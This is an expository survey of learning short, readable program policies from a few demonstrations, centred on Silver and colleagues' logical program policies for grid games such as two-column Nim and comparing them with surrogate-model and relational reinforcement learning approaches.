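# Learning short, readable program policies from a few demonstrations

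## Programs as policies, and learning them from demonstrations

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, which stores what it has learned in thousands or millions of numerical weights. A programmatic policy is instead a short program in a defined language, such as "if there is a marker in this cell, pick it up and step forward". Researchers have learned such programs from very little data, sometimes a single recorded run of an expert doing the task.

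Researchers look for short programs because a person might be able to read them, and because a short program has little room to memorise its examples, so one that reproduces them may well work in situations the expert never showed. In the best-known attempt, *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020) learned policies for six strategy games on grids from a handful of demonstrations each. The simplest game, a version of Nim, is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary.

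### Two-column Nim

The board is a grid two cells wide. Each column holds a stack of matchsticks, with empty cells above. When a player clicks on a matchstick, it disappears along with every matchstick above it. The opponent then does the same, and whoever takes the last matchstick wins. Clicking an empty cell does nothing.

A state is the full layout of the board at one moment, and an action is a click on one cell. A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. A task instance is the game with a specific board size and starting position. Silver and colleagues choose a random height between 2 and 20 cells and fill each of the two columns with anything from one stick to the full height, making sure the columns start unequal. A demonstration is one game played by an expert, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The opponent plays perfectly, and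 its replies count as part of the environment.

With columns of 5 and 3, the winning move is to click the fourth stick from the bottom of the taller column. This removes sticks four and five and leaves the columns level at 3 and 3. The opponent must then take sticks from one column, which makes the columns unequal, and the player levels them again. If the opponent leaves 1 and 3, for example, the player clicks the second stick of the taller column and leaves 1 and 1. The opponent takes one stick and the player takes the last. Every round shrinks the columns, so the player who keeps levelling them always takes the last stick. Any other opening click on a stick lets the opponent level the columns first, which loses against perfect play.

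The winning cell has a simple local description. It holds a stick, the cell beside it is empty, and the cell diagonally below it, in the other column, holds a stick. The same description works for columns of 5 and 3 sticks and for columns of 19 and 18. It needs an extra clause for when the other column is already empty, because the correct click is then the bottom stick, which has only the edge of the board diagonally below it.

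### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning is the attempt to acquire a policy from the behaviour of a proficient agent, the expert. This is roughly the definition in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025). Decision problems are usually formalised as Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward that scores what the agent does. Imitation learners typically never see the reward, or don't use it, and instead try to match a record of the expert's behaviour.

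Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to do this. It trains a policy by supervised learning, treating each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as its label. Because the policy's actions affect which states it reaches next, a small mistake can lead it to a state that no demonstration covered, where it does worse and drifts further off. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list this mismatch between training states and encountered states, known as covariate shift, among the method's main weaknesses. The drift hardly matters in Nim, since the first wrong move already loses the game.

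Silver and colleagues use behaviour cloning, which many researchers conclude overfits too badly to work from a few examples. They attribute the overfitting to two causes: the set of policies the learner can choose from is too loosely constrained when it includes every function a neural network can compute, and the learner has no strong preference for simple policies before it sees the data. Their method changes only the kind of policy and the preference among policies.

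### Which clicks are allowed

The policy starts from a classifier h(s, a), a function that takes a state s and one proposed action a. It returns 1 if the policy may take that action in that state and 0 if it may not. The policy then picks uniformly at random among the allowed actions:

π(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σ h(s, a′), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

A Nim board six cells high has twelve possible clicks. With columns of 5 and 3, a correct h returns 1 for the fourth stick of the taller column and 0 for the other eleven cells, so the policy makes the winning click with probability 1. In a game with three equally good moves, h would return 1 for all three, and the policy would choose each with probability 1/3. This suits an expert who picks at random among optimal actions, because the learner doesn't have to explain why the expert chose one over another.

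If h returns 0 for every action, the formula would divide by zero, so Silver and colleagues make every action equally likely instead. The levelling rule returns 0 for every action when the columns are already level. But a player who follows the rule never faces level columns on their own turn, because the game starts with unequal columns and any move the opponent makes from level columns leaves them unequal.

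This arrangement also works on boards of any size. The classifier h takes one proposed click at a time, so a larger board only requires more calls to the same function. A network with one output per action requires the number of actions to be fixed in advance, and these Nim boards range from 4 to 40 cells. For their standard convolutional network (the type commonly used on images), Silver and colleagues padded every grid to a common height and width.

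The contents of h matter just as much. A rule that mentions "row four" will run on any board but fail on most. The rules in this system describe cells by their position relative to the click, or to some cell with a given content, and never refer to the size of the grid. Each rule joins small yes-or-no programs with "and", "or" and "not", and the result is called a logical program policy.

### Languages and program synthesis

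Those small programs come from program synthesis, the automatic writing of code from a specification. *An Introduction to Herb.jl* (Hinnerichs, Gardos Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines a synthesis problem by a specification of what the program should do (often a list of inputs with the desired outputs) and a grammar that determines which programs are allowed. A search procedure then looks through the allowed programs for one that meets the specification.

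In their worked example, the specification is a set of four input-output examples: the program must turn 0 into 1, 1 into 3, 2 into 5 and 3 into 7. The grammar allows the input x, the numbers 1 and 2, addition and multiplication. A search through ever larger programs returns x + (1 + x). For the input 5, which is not among the examples, this program gives 11.

That result was not luck, because every program in this grammar that fits the examples computes 2x + 1. Programs in the grammar can compute only polynomials in x with non-negative whole-number coefficients. The first example forces the constant term to be 1, the second forces the remaining coefficients to add up to 2, and the third rules out x² and higher powers. The guarantee no longer holds if the grammar also includes if-then-else and a test for equality, which Hinnerichs and colleagues add a little later. The program "If x equals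 5, return 1; otherwise return x + (1 + x)" then fits all four examples but gives the wrong output for 5. Some further preference has to rule it out, and the obvious candidate is a preference for shorter programs.

A richer grammar also makes the search slower, since the number of programs grows exponentially with their depth. The standard remedy is a domain-specific language, or DSL, a small programming language with building blocks chosen for one family of tasks. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, treats this restriction as the most basic way to make learning programs from examples practical. For example, searching for a Nim policy is feasible in a language limited to looking at cells and checking their contents, but would be hopeless in all of Python. However, the search can never find a tactic that the DSL cannot express, no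 matter how many demonstrations the expert supplies.

For policies, the demonstrations replace the input-output examples and the DSL replaces the grammar. The expert's recorded clicks are examples where h should return 1. The demonstrations contain no examples where h should return 0, so the learning algorithm has to generate approximate ones.

### Fit, transfer and readability

Work on programmatic policies tends to conflate three claims: that the program fits the demonstrations, that it transfers to instances nobody demonstrated, and that people can read it. Each needs different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

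Fit is the easiest to check, by running the program on the demonstrated states and seeing whether it allows the expert's actions. But a short, readable program that fits perfectly can still be useless. Suppose the only data are the opening click of the game with columns of 5 and 3. The rule "click the fourth stick of the taller column" fits that click, but on columns of 7 and 2 it leaves 3 and 2, and the opponent levels the columns and wins.

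Testing whether a policy transfers requires new instances, so Silver and colleagues score a learned policy by the fraction of held-out trials in which it reaches the goal, which in Nim means winning. They use this score instead of agreement with the expert because they assume that the expert plays optimally. Their score is the stricter test in a game where one mistake can lose, since a policy that agreed with the expert on nine clicks out of ten could still lose most of its games.

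Readability depends on the reader, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) finds no clear definition of an interpretable policy and no settled way to measure interpretability. Researchers do agree on a related notion, "simulatability", which concerns how well a person can understand what the policy will do in a given state. By that standard, writing a policy as code does little to show that it is readable, because a reader may understand every line and still be unable to work out the next click.

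Two other methods are important comparisons for program policies. A neural classifier computes the same yes-or-no function h with a trained network instead of a program. Relational reinforcement learning learns policies over objects and relations, such as on(a, b) for "a is on b". A researcher supplies the relations in advance.

### Demonstrations, rewards and networks to copy

Much of the literature on programmatic policies is not about learning from demonstrations in this sense, and its results are easy to misapply here.

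Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the program that would earn the highest reward driving a simulated racing car. They first trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then searched for a program whose outputs stayed close to the network's. During the search, they let the current program drive, collected the situations it got into, and used the network to label each one with the right action. Without this step, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap.

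Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also copied a trained network, this time into a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. They used the network's estimates of how much reward each action would bring to identify which mistakes would lose the most reward. For the video game Pong, they ran 80 rounds of 10 games each, and the resulting tree played perfectly and had 769 nodes. They chose trees because software can prove things about them, such as how far the inputs can shift before the chosen action changes. Readability was not the purpose, and few people would want to read a tree of that size.

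Both projects use imitation, as does the work of Silver and colleagues, but they learn from a trained network instead of recorded demonstrations. The network can label any state, including the unusual ones that only a half-finished program reaches, so it supplies the data that behaviour cloning lacks. Five recorded games of Nim contain only the states a good player visits and one chosen action in each. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly classifies both 2018 papers under surrogate models, meaning readable stand-ins for an opaque policy, and separates them from policies that are readable from the start.

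Evidence about transfer shows why the separation matters. Verma and colleagues' programs finished their laps on four race tracks not used in training, while the neural networks crashed every time. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs' advantage came from driving more slowly, so they halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained new networks. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the easier training track, but 76% of those completed one of its two unseen tracks and 69% completed the other. On the harder training track, 4 of 15 succeeded, and all four completed both of its unseen tracks.

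So the original gap came at least partly from the reward. Because there is no reward to adjust when learning from a few demonstrations, we can't assume that either the first result or its correction applies there.

Another of their repairs applies more widely because it concerns the learner's inputs. In Karel, a grid world with a small robot, earlier programs had sensed only the cells around the robot, while one of the networks they beat took in the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network the narrow view plus a record of its last action, and trained it on grids no larger than 12 by 12. It scored perfectly on 100 by 100 grids in four of five tasks. A network trained on demonstrations can also be given a narrow view, and if a comparison gives one only to the program, any advantage the program shows may come from its inputs.

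## Choosing the language: detectors that look any distance

A narrow view of the grid helps a policy generalize to larger boards, but some tactics depend on distant cells. In Reach for the Star, another grid game that Silver and colleagues used, a robot has to build a staircase to a star that may be eleven rows above it, and where each block should go depends on the star's position. Their domain-specific language meets both needs with only five built-in operations, called methods. Every program starts at a single cell, and one of the methods is a loop that can extend a check to the far side of a board of any size.

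Each program in this language is a feature detector, a small program that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. A logical program policy joins these detectors.

### Five methods and one pointer

A detector works by moving an attention pointer, a marker for the cell it is checking. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logic over Programs* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, Silver, Allen and colleagues modelled the pointer on the way people shift their attention around a scene. No program mentions the pointer by name, but every method places it, moves it or reads the cell under it.

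| Method | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `cell_is_value` | V → C | Compares the cell under the pointer with a given value |
| `shifted` | O × C → C | Moves the pointer once, then tests a condition there |
| `scanning` | O × C × C → C | Keeps moving the pointer until one of two conditions holds |
| `at_action_cell` | C → P | Places the pointer on the proposed click, then tests a condition |
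| `at_cell_with_value` | V × C → P | Places the pointer on a cell that holds a given value, then tests a condition |

The letters are types, which determine how the methods fit together. V is either a value that a cell can hold, such as "stick" or "empty", or a special token for any position off the board. O is an offset, a pair of whole numbers for the distance right and up, with negative numbers for left and down. C is a condition, which is true or false at the pointer's current position. P is a finished program, which is a feature detector. For example, `shifted` takes an offset and a condition and produces a new condition.

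Only the two methods whose names begin with "at" produce a P, so every detector begins with one of them. Only `cell_is_value` produces a condition without taking another condition as input, so every detector ends by comparing cells with values.

Take a Nim board six cells high, with five sticks in the left column and three in the right. Write each cell as (column, row), counting from the bottom left. This detector tests whether the cell to the right of the proposed click is empty:

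`at_action_cell(shifted((1, 0), cell_is_value(empty)))`

For a click on (1, 4), `at_action_cell` places the pointer on (1, 4), `shifted` moves it to (2, 4), and `cell_is_value` finds that cell empty, so the detector returns 1. For a click on (1, 3), the pointer ends on (2, 3), which holds a stick, so the detector returns 0. For a click on (2, 4), the pointer moves to (3, 4), which is off the board. The value there is the off-board token, not "empty", so the detector again returns 0.

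A detector that begins with `at_cell_with_value` ignores the proposed click and returns the same answer for every action in a given state. It suits objects that occur once, such as the star. If several cells hold the value, the pointer may land on any of them, so a detector starting from "a cell with a stick" would not be very useful in Nim.

### The Nim tactic in two clauses

In words, the winning cell in Nim holds a stick, has an empty cell beside it and has a stick diagonally below it in the other column, with an exception for when the other column is gone. Written in the language, the tactic needs no exception:

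```
( at_action_cell(cell_is_value(stick))
  and at_action_cell(shifted((1, 0), cell_is_value(empty)))
  and not at_action_cell(shifted((1, -1), cell_is_value(empty))) )
or
( at_action_cell(cell_is_value(stick))
  and at_action_cell(shifted((-1, 0), cell_is_value(empty)))
  and not at_action_cell(shifted((-1, -1), cell_is_value(empty))) )
```

The upper clause handles a taller left column, and the lower clause is its mirror image. Suppose the left column has *a* sticks, the right column has *b*, and the proposed click is on row *r* of the left column. The three detectors of the upper clause then require *r* ≤ *a*, *r* > *b*, and *r* − 1 ≤ *b*. Only *r* = *b* + 1 satisfies all three, and clicking there leaves both columns with *b* sticks.

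When the right column is empty, b is 0 and the correct click is the bottom stick, on row 1. The cell diagonally below it would be on row 0, which is off the board. The off-board token is not "empty", so the negated detector returns 1 and the clause allows the click. On row 2, the diagonal cell is on the board and empty, so the clause forbids the click. If the program had instead required a stick on the diagonal, it would have allowed no click here, and the policy would have picked a cell at random.

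Rewording the middle detector in the same way would break the program. If it tested "the cell to the right is not a stick" instead of "the cell to the right is empty", every stick in the right column would pass the upper clause, because both positions to its right are off the board. The two wordings mean the same thing in the middle of a board but differ at the edge, so a designer has to decide what a detector returns for positions off the board.

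A policy found by the learning algorithm relies on the same convention. *Few-Shot Imitation Learning with Disjunctions of Conjunctions of Programs* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper about a four-method forerunner of the language, gives the program learned for Nim. The program has the same two clauses, including "not empty" for the diagonal cell. The clause for the right column also redundantly checks that the cell to the right of the click is not empty. That cell is always off the board, so the clause could never allow a click if off-board positions counted as empty.

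Silver and colleagues write every policy as an "or" of "and" clauses, a shape that logicians call disjunctive normal form:

h(s, a) = (f₁₁ ∧ f₁₂ ∧ …) ∨ (f₂₁ ∧ f₂₂ ∧ …) ∨ … ∨ (fₘ₁ ∧ fₘ₂ ∧ …)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", m is the number of clauses, and each f is one detector's output for (s, a) or the negation of that output. The Nim program has m = 2, with three detectors in each clause. A policy allows an action when at least one clause is true, so each clause describes a sufficient reason to act.

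Restricting policies to this form loses no expressive power, because every combination of "and", "or" and "not" has an equivalent in it. But the equivalent can be much longer. "(p or q) and (r or t)" becomes four clauses, and ten pairs like "(p or q)" joined by "and" become 1,024.

### Scanning as a loop

The Nim detectors never move more than one cell from the click. `scanning` removes that limit. It takes an offset and two conditions, here called the success condition and the failure condition, and runs a loop:

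1. Move the pointer by the offset.
2. If the success condition holds at the new position, return 1.
3. If the failure condition holds there, return 0.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

A scan that runs off the board without meeting either condition also returns 0. Silver and colleagues suggest using a scan to test whether blocks fill every cell below the star. The scan can start at the star and move down one cell at a time, succeeding if it reaches the floor and failing if it reaches an empty cell. The same line of code works whether the star is two rows up or eleven. Such a detector is unbounded because the number of cells it checks depends on the board, not on the length of the program.

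Their best-known example is a chess queen. One of the games, Checkmate Tactic, has a white king, a white queen and a black king on a rectangular board of any size. A queen can move diagonally to a cell only if no piece stands in between. To test this for a queen below and to the left of the proposed destination, with the white king as the possible obstacle, a designer can write:

`at_action_cell(scanning((-1, -1), cell_is_value(queen), cell_is_value(white_king)))`

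With the queen at (1, 1), the scan runs as follows on boards of several sizes.

| Board | White king | Proposed click | Path of the pointer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | off the path | (3, 3) | (2, 2), then the queen | 1 |
| 8 × 8 | off the path | (8, 8) | six cells, then the queen | 1 |
| 8 × 8 | (4, 4) | (8, 8) | three cells, then the king | 0 |
| 8 × 8 | off the path | (8, 7) | six cells, then off the board | 0 |
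| 30 × 30 | off the path | (30, 30) | 28 cells, then the queen | 1 |

Without the loop, the policy would need a separate clause for each distance, such as "the queen is one cell away" or "the queen is two cells away and the cell between is empty". Checking for a queen d cells away takes d detectors, so covering a single direction on an n × n board takes 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 detectors. That is 28 for an 8 × 8 board and 190 for a 20 × 20 board, and the program written for the 20 × 20 board would still fail when a queen crossed a 21 × 21 board from corner to corner.

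The loop also lets a single move support the scanning detector at every distance. If the expert moves the queen three cells, the version without a loop gains support only for its three-cell clause. A few games on small boards can therefore lead to a policy for large ones, but only if distance is irrelevant. For a king, which moves one cell at a time, the right generalisation would be `shifted` rather than a scan.

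The queen detector is flawed because a black king on the path would not stop the scan. The failure condition compares the cell with one value, and "not" applies only to whole detectors, so there is no direct way to make a scan stop at every non-empty cell. The fix is to use a separate scan for each kind of obstacle and join the scans with "and". Silver and colleagues found this pattern in a policy learned for Stop the Fall, a game where the player builds a landing stack under a parachutist. One clause contains two upward scans, which together check that the parachutist comes before any block the player has drawn and any block that was there from the start.

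Since `scanning` accepts any condition, its conditions can be scans too. The following detector moves right from the click, one column at a time, and at each stop scans upwards for the star:

`at_action_cell(scanning((1, 0), scanning((0, 1), cell_is_value(star), cell_is_value(off_board)), cell_is_value(off_board)))`

It returns 1 if the star is anywhere above and to the right of the click. Two nested loops are enough to search a whole rectangle of the board.

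### Counting, lists and memory

A scan can cross any number of cells, but it can't return how many it crossed. No detector stores a number, adds two numbers or compares two totals, so the language can't express a tactic such as "press the button when there are more red cells than blue ones" for boards of arbitrary size.

Nim would run into this limit with a third column. Levelling two columns would no longer guarantee a win. If the player leaves 2, 2 and 1, the opponent can take the single stick, and the player then faces 2 and 2, which is a losing position. The known winning strategy uses the binary digits of all the column heights. A designer could list the winning moves for short columns, but a list covering columns of any height would be infinite.

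Some tactics that seem to need counting can avoid it. In a staircase, each step is one cell across and one cell up, so its cells lie on a diagonal. A scan with offset (1, 1) that ends at the star therefore tests whether the click is equally far below and to the left of the star, without measuring either distance.

The language also has no data structures, such as a list of cells already checked, so its detectors can't keep track of an irregular region. In Fence In, a game set in Minecraft, the player places fences to shut in a sheep. The game checks whether the sheep is enclosed by finding every cell connected to the sheep's and seeing whether any of them touches the edge of the grid. The detectors can't do this, but the expert doesn't need to. It builds a straight row of fences just below the sheep, from the nearest existing fence on the left to the nearest on the right, and `scanning` handles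 straight lines well. Silver and colleagues reported that they were working on languages with counting and simple data structures.

The policy also has no memory of earlier steps. The classifier h depends only on the current state and one proposed action, so the policy must behave the same way whenever the same board appears. In Checkmate Tactic, a player moves a piece with two clicks, one to select it and one to choose its destination. If the board looked the same after the first click, the policy could not tell whether it had already selected the queen. Silver and colleagues explain that the game avoids this problem by giving a selected piece a different cell value from an unselected one.

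### What a designer pays for a richer language

A designer could add counting, lists or a primitive (a basic building block) for "the nearest obstacle" to the language. Silver and colleagues advise making the necessary programs as short as possible while keeping the language small, so that the search finds those programs soon. These aims conflict because a new primitive shortens the programs that use it but gives the search more programs to consider.

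The number of detectors grows quickly with the number of values a cell can take. The following count includes only detectors that begin at the click, use one of the eight offsets to a neighbouring cell, and contain no nested scans or shifts. With k possible values, k detectors check the clicked cell, 8k check a neighbour, and 8k² scan with two simple conditions. The total is 99 for the three values in Nim (stick, empty and off-board) and 729 for nine values. Tripling the number of values multiplies the number of scans by nine, and many of the new ones are useless in any given game.

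A more powerful primitive can still be worth adding. *What to Represent, How to Act* (2026) presents TwoLIP, a system in which a large language model writes the feature detectors for five of these games as short Python functions. For Checkmate Tactic, one detector tests whether the queen has a clear line to the clicked cell. In the five-method language, this test takes 16 scans to cover all eight directions with either king as a possible obstacle.

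Each primitive encodes prior knowledge about the tasks. `shifted` reflects the assumption that nearby cells matter and that a local pattern means the same thing anywhere on the board. `scanning` reflects the assumption that some relations hold regardless of distance. The designers did not build in left-right symmetry, although a "beside" primitive covering both directions would have halved the Nim program. Silver and colleagues call this kind of design "meta-feature engineering", because the designer supplies the means of generating features rather than the features themselves. This takes less work than writing detectors for each game, but the designer still needs a good idea of what the games have in common. Silver and colleagues say that card games or arithmetic problems would need a different language.

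A wrong guess by the designer can sometimes be detected from the demonstrations. TwoLIP looks for what *What to Represent, How to Act* calls feature collisions, in which every detector gives the same output for a click the expert made and one the expert did not make. No formula over those detectors can then allow one click and forbid the other. The fewest possible classification errors can be calculated by grouping the examples with identical outputs, taking the smaller of the number of expert clicks and the number of other clicks in each group, and adding up the results.

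On the Nim board with columns of 5 and 3, if the only detector tests for a stick, it can't distinguish the correct click from seven wrong ones, so at least one error is unavoidable. Adding detectors for an empty cell on the left and on the right leaves only two clicks indistinguishable, those on the fourth and fifth sticks of the taller column, but an error is still unavoidable. Adding a detector for the diagonal cell separates these two.

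Removing collisions doesn't guarantee transfer, though, since a detector for "row four" would also separate those two sticks.

### Adapting the language to Breakout and to foraging

Silver and colleagues tried their language on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle left and right to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The four actions are left, right, fire and do nothing. None of them is a click on a cell, so `at_action_cell` has nowhere to place the pointer. Silver and colleagues replaced that method with four checks, `action_is_left`, `action_is_right`, `action_is_fire` and `action_is_noop`, and kept the other four methods.

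The change breaks the direct link between an action and a place. In Nim, one detector can test the surroundings of the proposed click. In Breakout, a detector that examines the screen has to use `at_cell_with_value` to start from an object, and the logical formula has to connect what the detector finds with an action, as in "the action is left, and the paddle is to the right of the ball".

Silver and colleagues made larger changes to the state. A single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and the policy has no memory of the previous image. So they stacked two consecutive images and assigned a separate cell value to each pair of colours a pixel could show across them. This produced a grid of 210 × 160 cells with 15 possible values. They then limited the detectors to the four values that involve the colours of the paddle and the ball, which they call a "problem-specific hack".

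With the restriction to four values, they generated 120,000 programs, and they estimated that all 15 values would have required around 5 million. The estimate is plausible because a detector that starts from an object and runs a simple scan has three slots for values, and there are about 53 times as many ways to fill them with 15 values as with 4. The list of methods hardly changed between the grid games and Breakout, but the designers added a good deal of knowledge by choosing what counts as a cell value and which values matter.

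Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2022), in *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the methods much more. Their agents walk around a grid and pick up fruit, sometimes by cooperating, and the demonstrations come from a trained neural network. They too replaced `at_action_cell` with action checks, one for each compass direction and one for picking up fruit. Unlike the Breakout checks, each takes a condition to test along with the action. They dropped `scanning` and wrote more specific primitives by hand, such as `fruit_is_east` and `fruit_is_pickable`, so that the detectors could describe a state concisely.

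A primitive like `fruit_is_east` works at any distance without a loop in the learned program because the designer has built the search into the primitive. It does not check whether the path is clear. Eberhardinger and colleagues observed that agents sharing the same program got stuck more often, for example when one blocked another's way to a fruit, and they acknowledge that their language does not adequately represent objects between an agent and its target. A scan could have detected an obstacle in a straight line, as it does for the queen, but finding a way around it would have required more.

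## Hand-designed relations or generated features

A hand-written primitive such as `fruit_is_east` is a relation between an agent and an object. Researchers had been learning policies from such relations for about two decades when Silver and colleagues proposed generating features from a small language instead. Some relational learners also generate their features, and one of them learned from towers of five blocks and then solved problems with 200. Silver and colleagues describe relational learners as dependent on relations that are fixed, finite and usually designed by the programmer, which fits the two papers they cite as examples of relational reinforcement learning but not these other systems.

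### Learning from facts about blocks

*Relational reinforcement learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Blockeel, 1998) combined learning from rewards with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001) expanded it in a journal paper of the same title. Their test domain was the blocks world, where an agent moves blocks one at a time between towers and a table.

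A relational learner describes a state as a list of facts, such as on(c, b), on(b, a) and clear(c), where "clear" means that nothing is on top. The researcher can add background knowledge, such as the relation above(X, Y), which is true when X is anywhere over Y in the same tower. If the goal is to clear block a, a good policy needs one rule:

move(X, table) if clear(X) and above(X, a)

X is a variable that can stand for any block, so the rule works for a tower of any height.

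To learn from rewards, the agent estimates the value of each action in each state. The relational learner stores these estimates in a decision tree with logical tests. Suppose that clearing block a earns a reward of 1, and that every extra move before the reward multiplies its value by 0.9. In one state, c is on b, b is on a, and d is on the table. In another, b is on a, while c and d are on the table. Together, the two states allow ten moves.

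| Move | Number of moves | Value of each |
|---|---|---|
| b off a | 3 | 1 |
| c off b, to the table or onto d | 2 | 0.9 |
| c onto d or d onto c, while only b is on a | 2 | 0.9 |
| c or d onto b, while only b is on a | 2 | 0.81 |
| d onto c, while c is on b and b is on a | 1 | 0.729 |

The learner starts with an empty tree, tries each available test at the root and keeps the one that leaves the values within each branch most alike. Among "is the moved block above a?", "is the moved block on a?" and "is the destination above a?", the last does best, putting the three lowest values in one branch and the remaining seven in the other. The learner then repeats the procedure in each branch. "Is the moved block on a?" separates the seven into 1 and 0.9, and "is the destination on a?" separates the three into 0.81 and 0.729. A test can also introduce a new variable, as in "is some block Y on X?",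 and tests further down the "yes" branch can refer to Y.

This tree fits all ten values but transfers badly. If the taller state also has a spare block e, the tree gives 0.9 to both the useless move of d onto e and the useful move of c off the tower. The values measure the distance to the goal, which changes with the number of blocks. Džeroski and colleagues also learned trees that only classify moves as optimal or not. In this example, such a tree needs a single test, because with any number of blocks, a move is optimal exactly when the moved block is above a. The classifier is the same kind of yes-or-no function as h in a logical program policy.

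The early results were modest. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the 2001 experiments used a separate policy for each of three goals (building one tower, unstacking everything, and putting a on b), with some generalisation across 3 to 10 blocks. Those goals are much easier than building an arbitrary configuration.

### Imitating an expert with many small trees

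Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains*, dropped the rewards and learned from recorded experts. Their policy gives each action a a score ψ(a, s) in state s and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = e^ψ(a, s) / Σ e^ψ(a′, s), with the sum again over all available actions.

The score is a sum of small relational trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This is called functional-gradient boosting. For every demonstrated state, the correction is 1 − π for the action the expert took and −π for every other action, where π is the action's current probability. With four actions that start out equally likely, the expert's action gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. The learner fits a tree to these numbers, adds it to the score, recalculates the probabilities and repeats, typically 20 times. Each tree is at most three tests deep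 and has about eight leaves. The tests can also count objects or take a maximum or average over them.

Natarajan and colleagues tried this on four tasks. In a blocks world, the expert took the top block off any tower with more than three blocks. They trained on problems with 5 to 15 blocks and tested on 25. In a 7 × 7 grid world, where players collected resources and fought dragons, they trained on 100 games by two people and tested on 40 games by a third. The other two tasks were controlling four traffic lights and playing out a simulated football attack with two attackers against one defender.

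Their method outperformed a single relational tree on all four. It also beat boosting without relations, which has to treat facts about different blocks as unrelated inputs. With 25 blocks, there are 303,600 possible towers of four, so a policy without variables is unlikely to cover them.

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how closely a policy reproduces the expert's choices, not how often it would complete its task. A perfect match scores 1. Boosting without relations stayed below 0.35 in the blocks world and at or below 0.27 on the traffic lights, while the relational method came close to 1 in the football task. The blocks world was the only task with test instances larger than the training ones, and Natarajan and colleagues left transfer from easy problems to harder ones for future work.

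The method also relied heavily on supplied knowledge. In the grid world, the researchers provided the relations and the hierarchy of goals and subgoals. The learner chose how to combine them but could not invent new relations.

### How far a relation can reach

Silver and colleagues object that relational learning requires someone to design the relations. They also object that relations are less expressive than programs, since one program can check whether a chess queen's diagonal is clear, but no relation over a fixed number of squares can. Whether this second objection holds depends on what the relational language allows.

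The weakest kind of language allows only relations that depend solely on the contents of a fixed number of cells. This is enough for two-column Nim, where three cells identify the winning click, and for testing whether a block has at least three others under it, which requires a chain of four blocks. But no fixed number is enough for a queen's path, for the same reason that detectors without a loop fail on larger boards.

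A stronger language adds quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for all". Suppose the designer supplies aligned(x, y), which is true when two cells lie on a common row, column or diagonal, and between(x, z, y), which is true when z lies on the straight line between x and y. Then the queen can move to an empty cell c if

∃q [ queen(q) ∧ aligned(q, c) ∧ ¬∃z ( between(q, z, c) ∧ occupied(z) ) ]

The formula is true when a queen is in line with c and no occupied cell lies between them. It refers to only three cells, but z ranges over the whole board, so it works at any distance. Any kind of piece blocks the line, whereas the five-method language needs a separate scan for each kind. The "aligned" condition is needed because a cell a knight's move from the queen has no cells between it and the queen, and would otherwise pass.

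Relational learners use formulas like this. In *Neural Logic Machines* (2019), a block is movable if no other block is both higher than it and at the same horizontal position. The formula covers towers of any height because the learner is given the comparison of coordinates.

Quantifiers are not enough if the designer supplies only adjacency, meaning which cells touch and in which direction. For example, suppose a queen is near one corner of an enormous, otherwise empty board. Cell A is very far away on the queen's diagonal, and cell B is next to A but not in line with the queen. The queen can move to A but not to B, so a correct formula must distinguish them.

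Each nested quantifier lets the formula introduce one more cell. The formula can describe that cell only by its contents and by which of the earlier cells it touches. To express that two cells are two steps apart, the formula introduces the cell in the middle. For four steps, it introduces the midpoint and then the midpoint of each half. Each further level roughly doubles the reach, so ten levels reach about a thousand steps. A formula has a fixed number of levels, and if the queen and the edges are beyond its reach, the surroundings of A and B look identical. The formula can still express that a queen exists somewhere, but not that it is on A's diagonal rather than B's. Logicians call this property locality, and Haim Gaifman proved the general theorem in 1982.

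Recursion removes the limit. Let next(X, Y) mean that Y is the cell diagonally below and to the left of X. Two rules then define a clear path in that direction:

```
clear_path(X, Y) if next(X, Y)
clear_path(X, Y) if next(X, Z) and empty(Z) and clear_path(Z, Y)
```

The second rule refers to itself, so it can apply as many times as the board requires. `scanning` is a restricted form of this repetition, with every step in the same fixed direction.

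Silver and colleagues are right about relations over a fixed number of squares, but relational learning isn't limited to those. A designer can supply the relation "between" or a language that allows recursion. The objection about labour is harder to dismiss, because a designer who supplies "between" has already done the part of the work that requires a loop.

### Relational systems that generate their features

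*Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages* (Martín and Geffner, 2004) describes Roni Khardon's early attempt, published in 1999. Khardon's system enumerated all rules with up to two conditions and three variables, then chose an ordered list of them that matched solved problems. The system generated the rules, but Khardon supplied "above" and "in place" by hand, and "in place" is most of the solution to a blocks-world problem.

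Martín and Geffner removed that help by supplying only "clear", "holding" and "on", with separate versions of "clear" and "on" for the current state and the goal. Their concept language, a notation for describing classes of objects, combines these with "and", "not" and "all the objects related to this one belong to class C". It can also follow a relation any number of steps (the relation's closure), so it derives "above" from "on". One short expression describes the blocks whose intended supports are all in their final positions, which is close to the predicate that Khardon had supplied.

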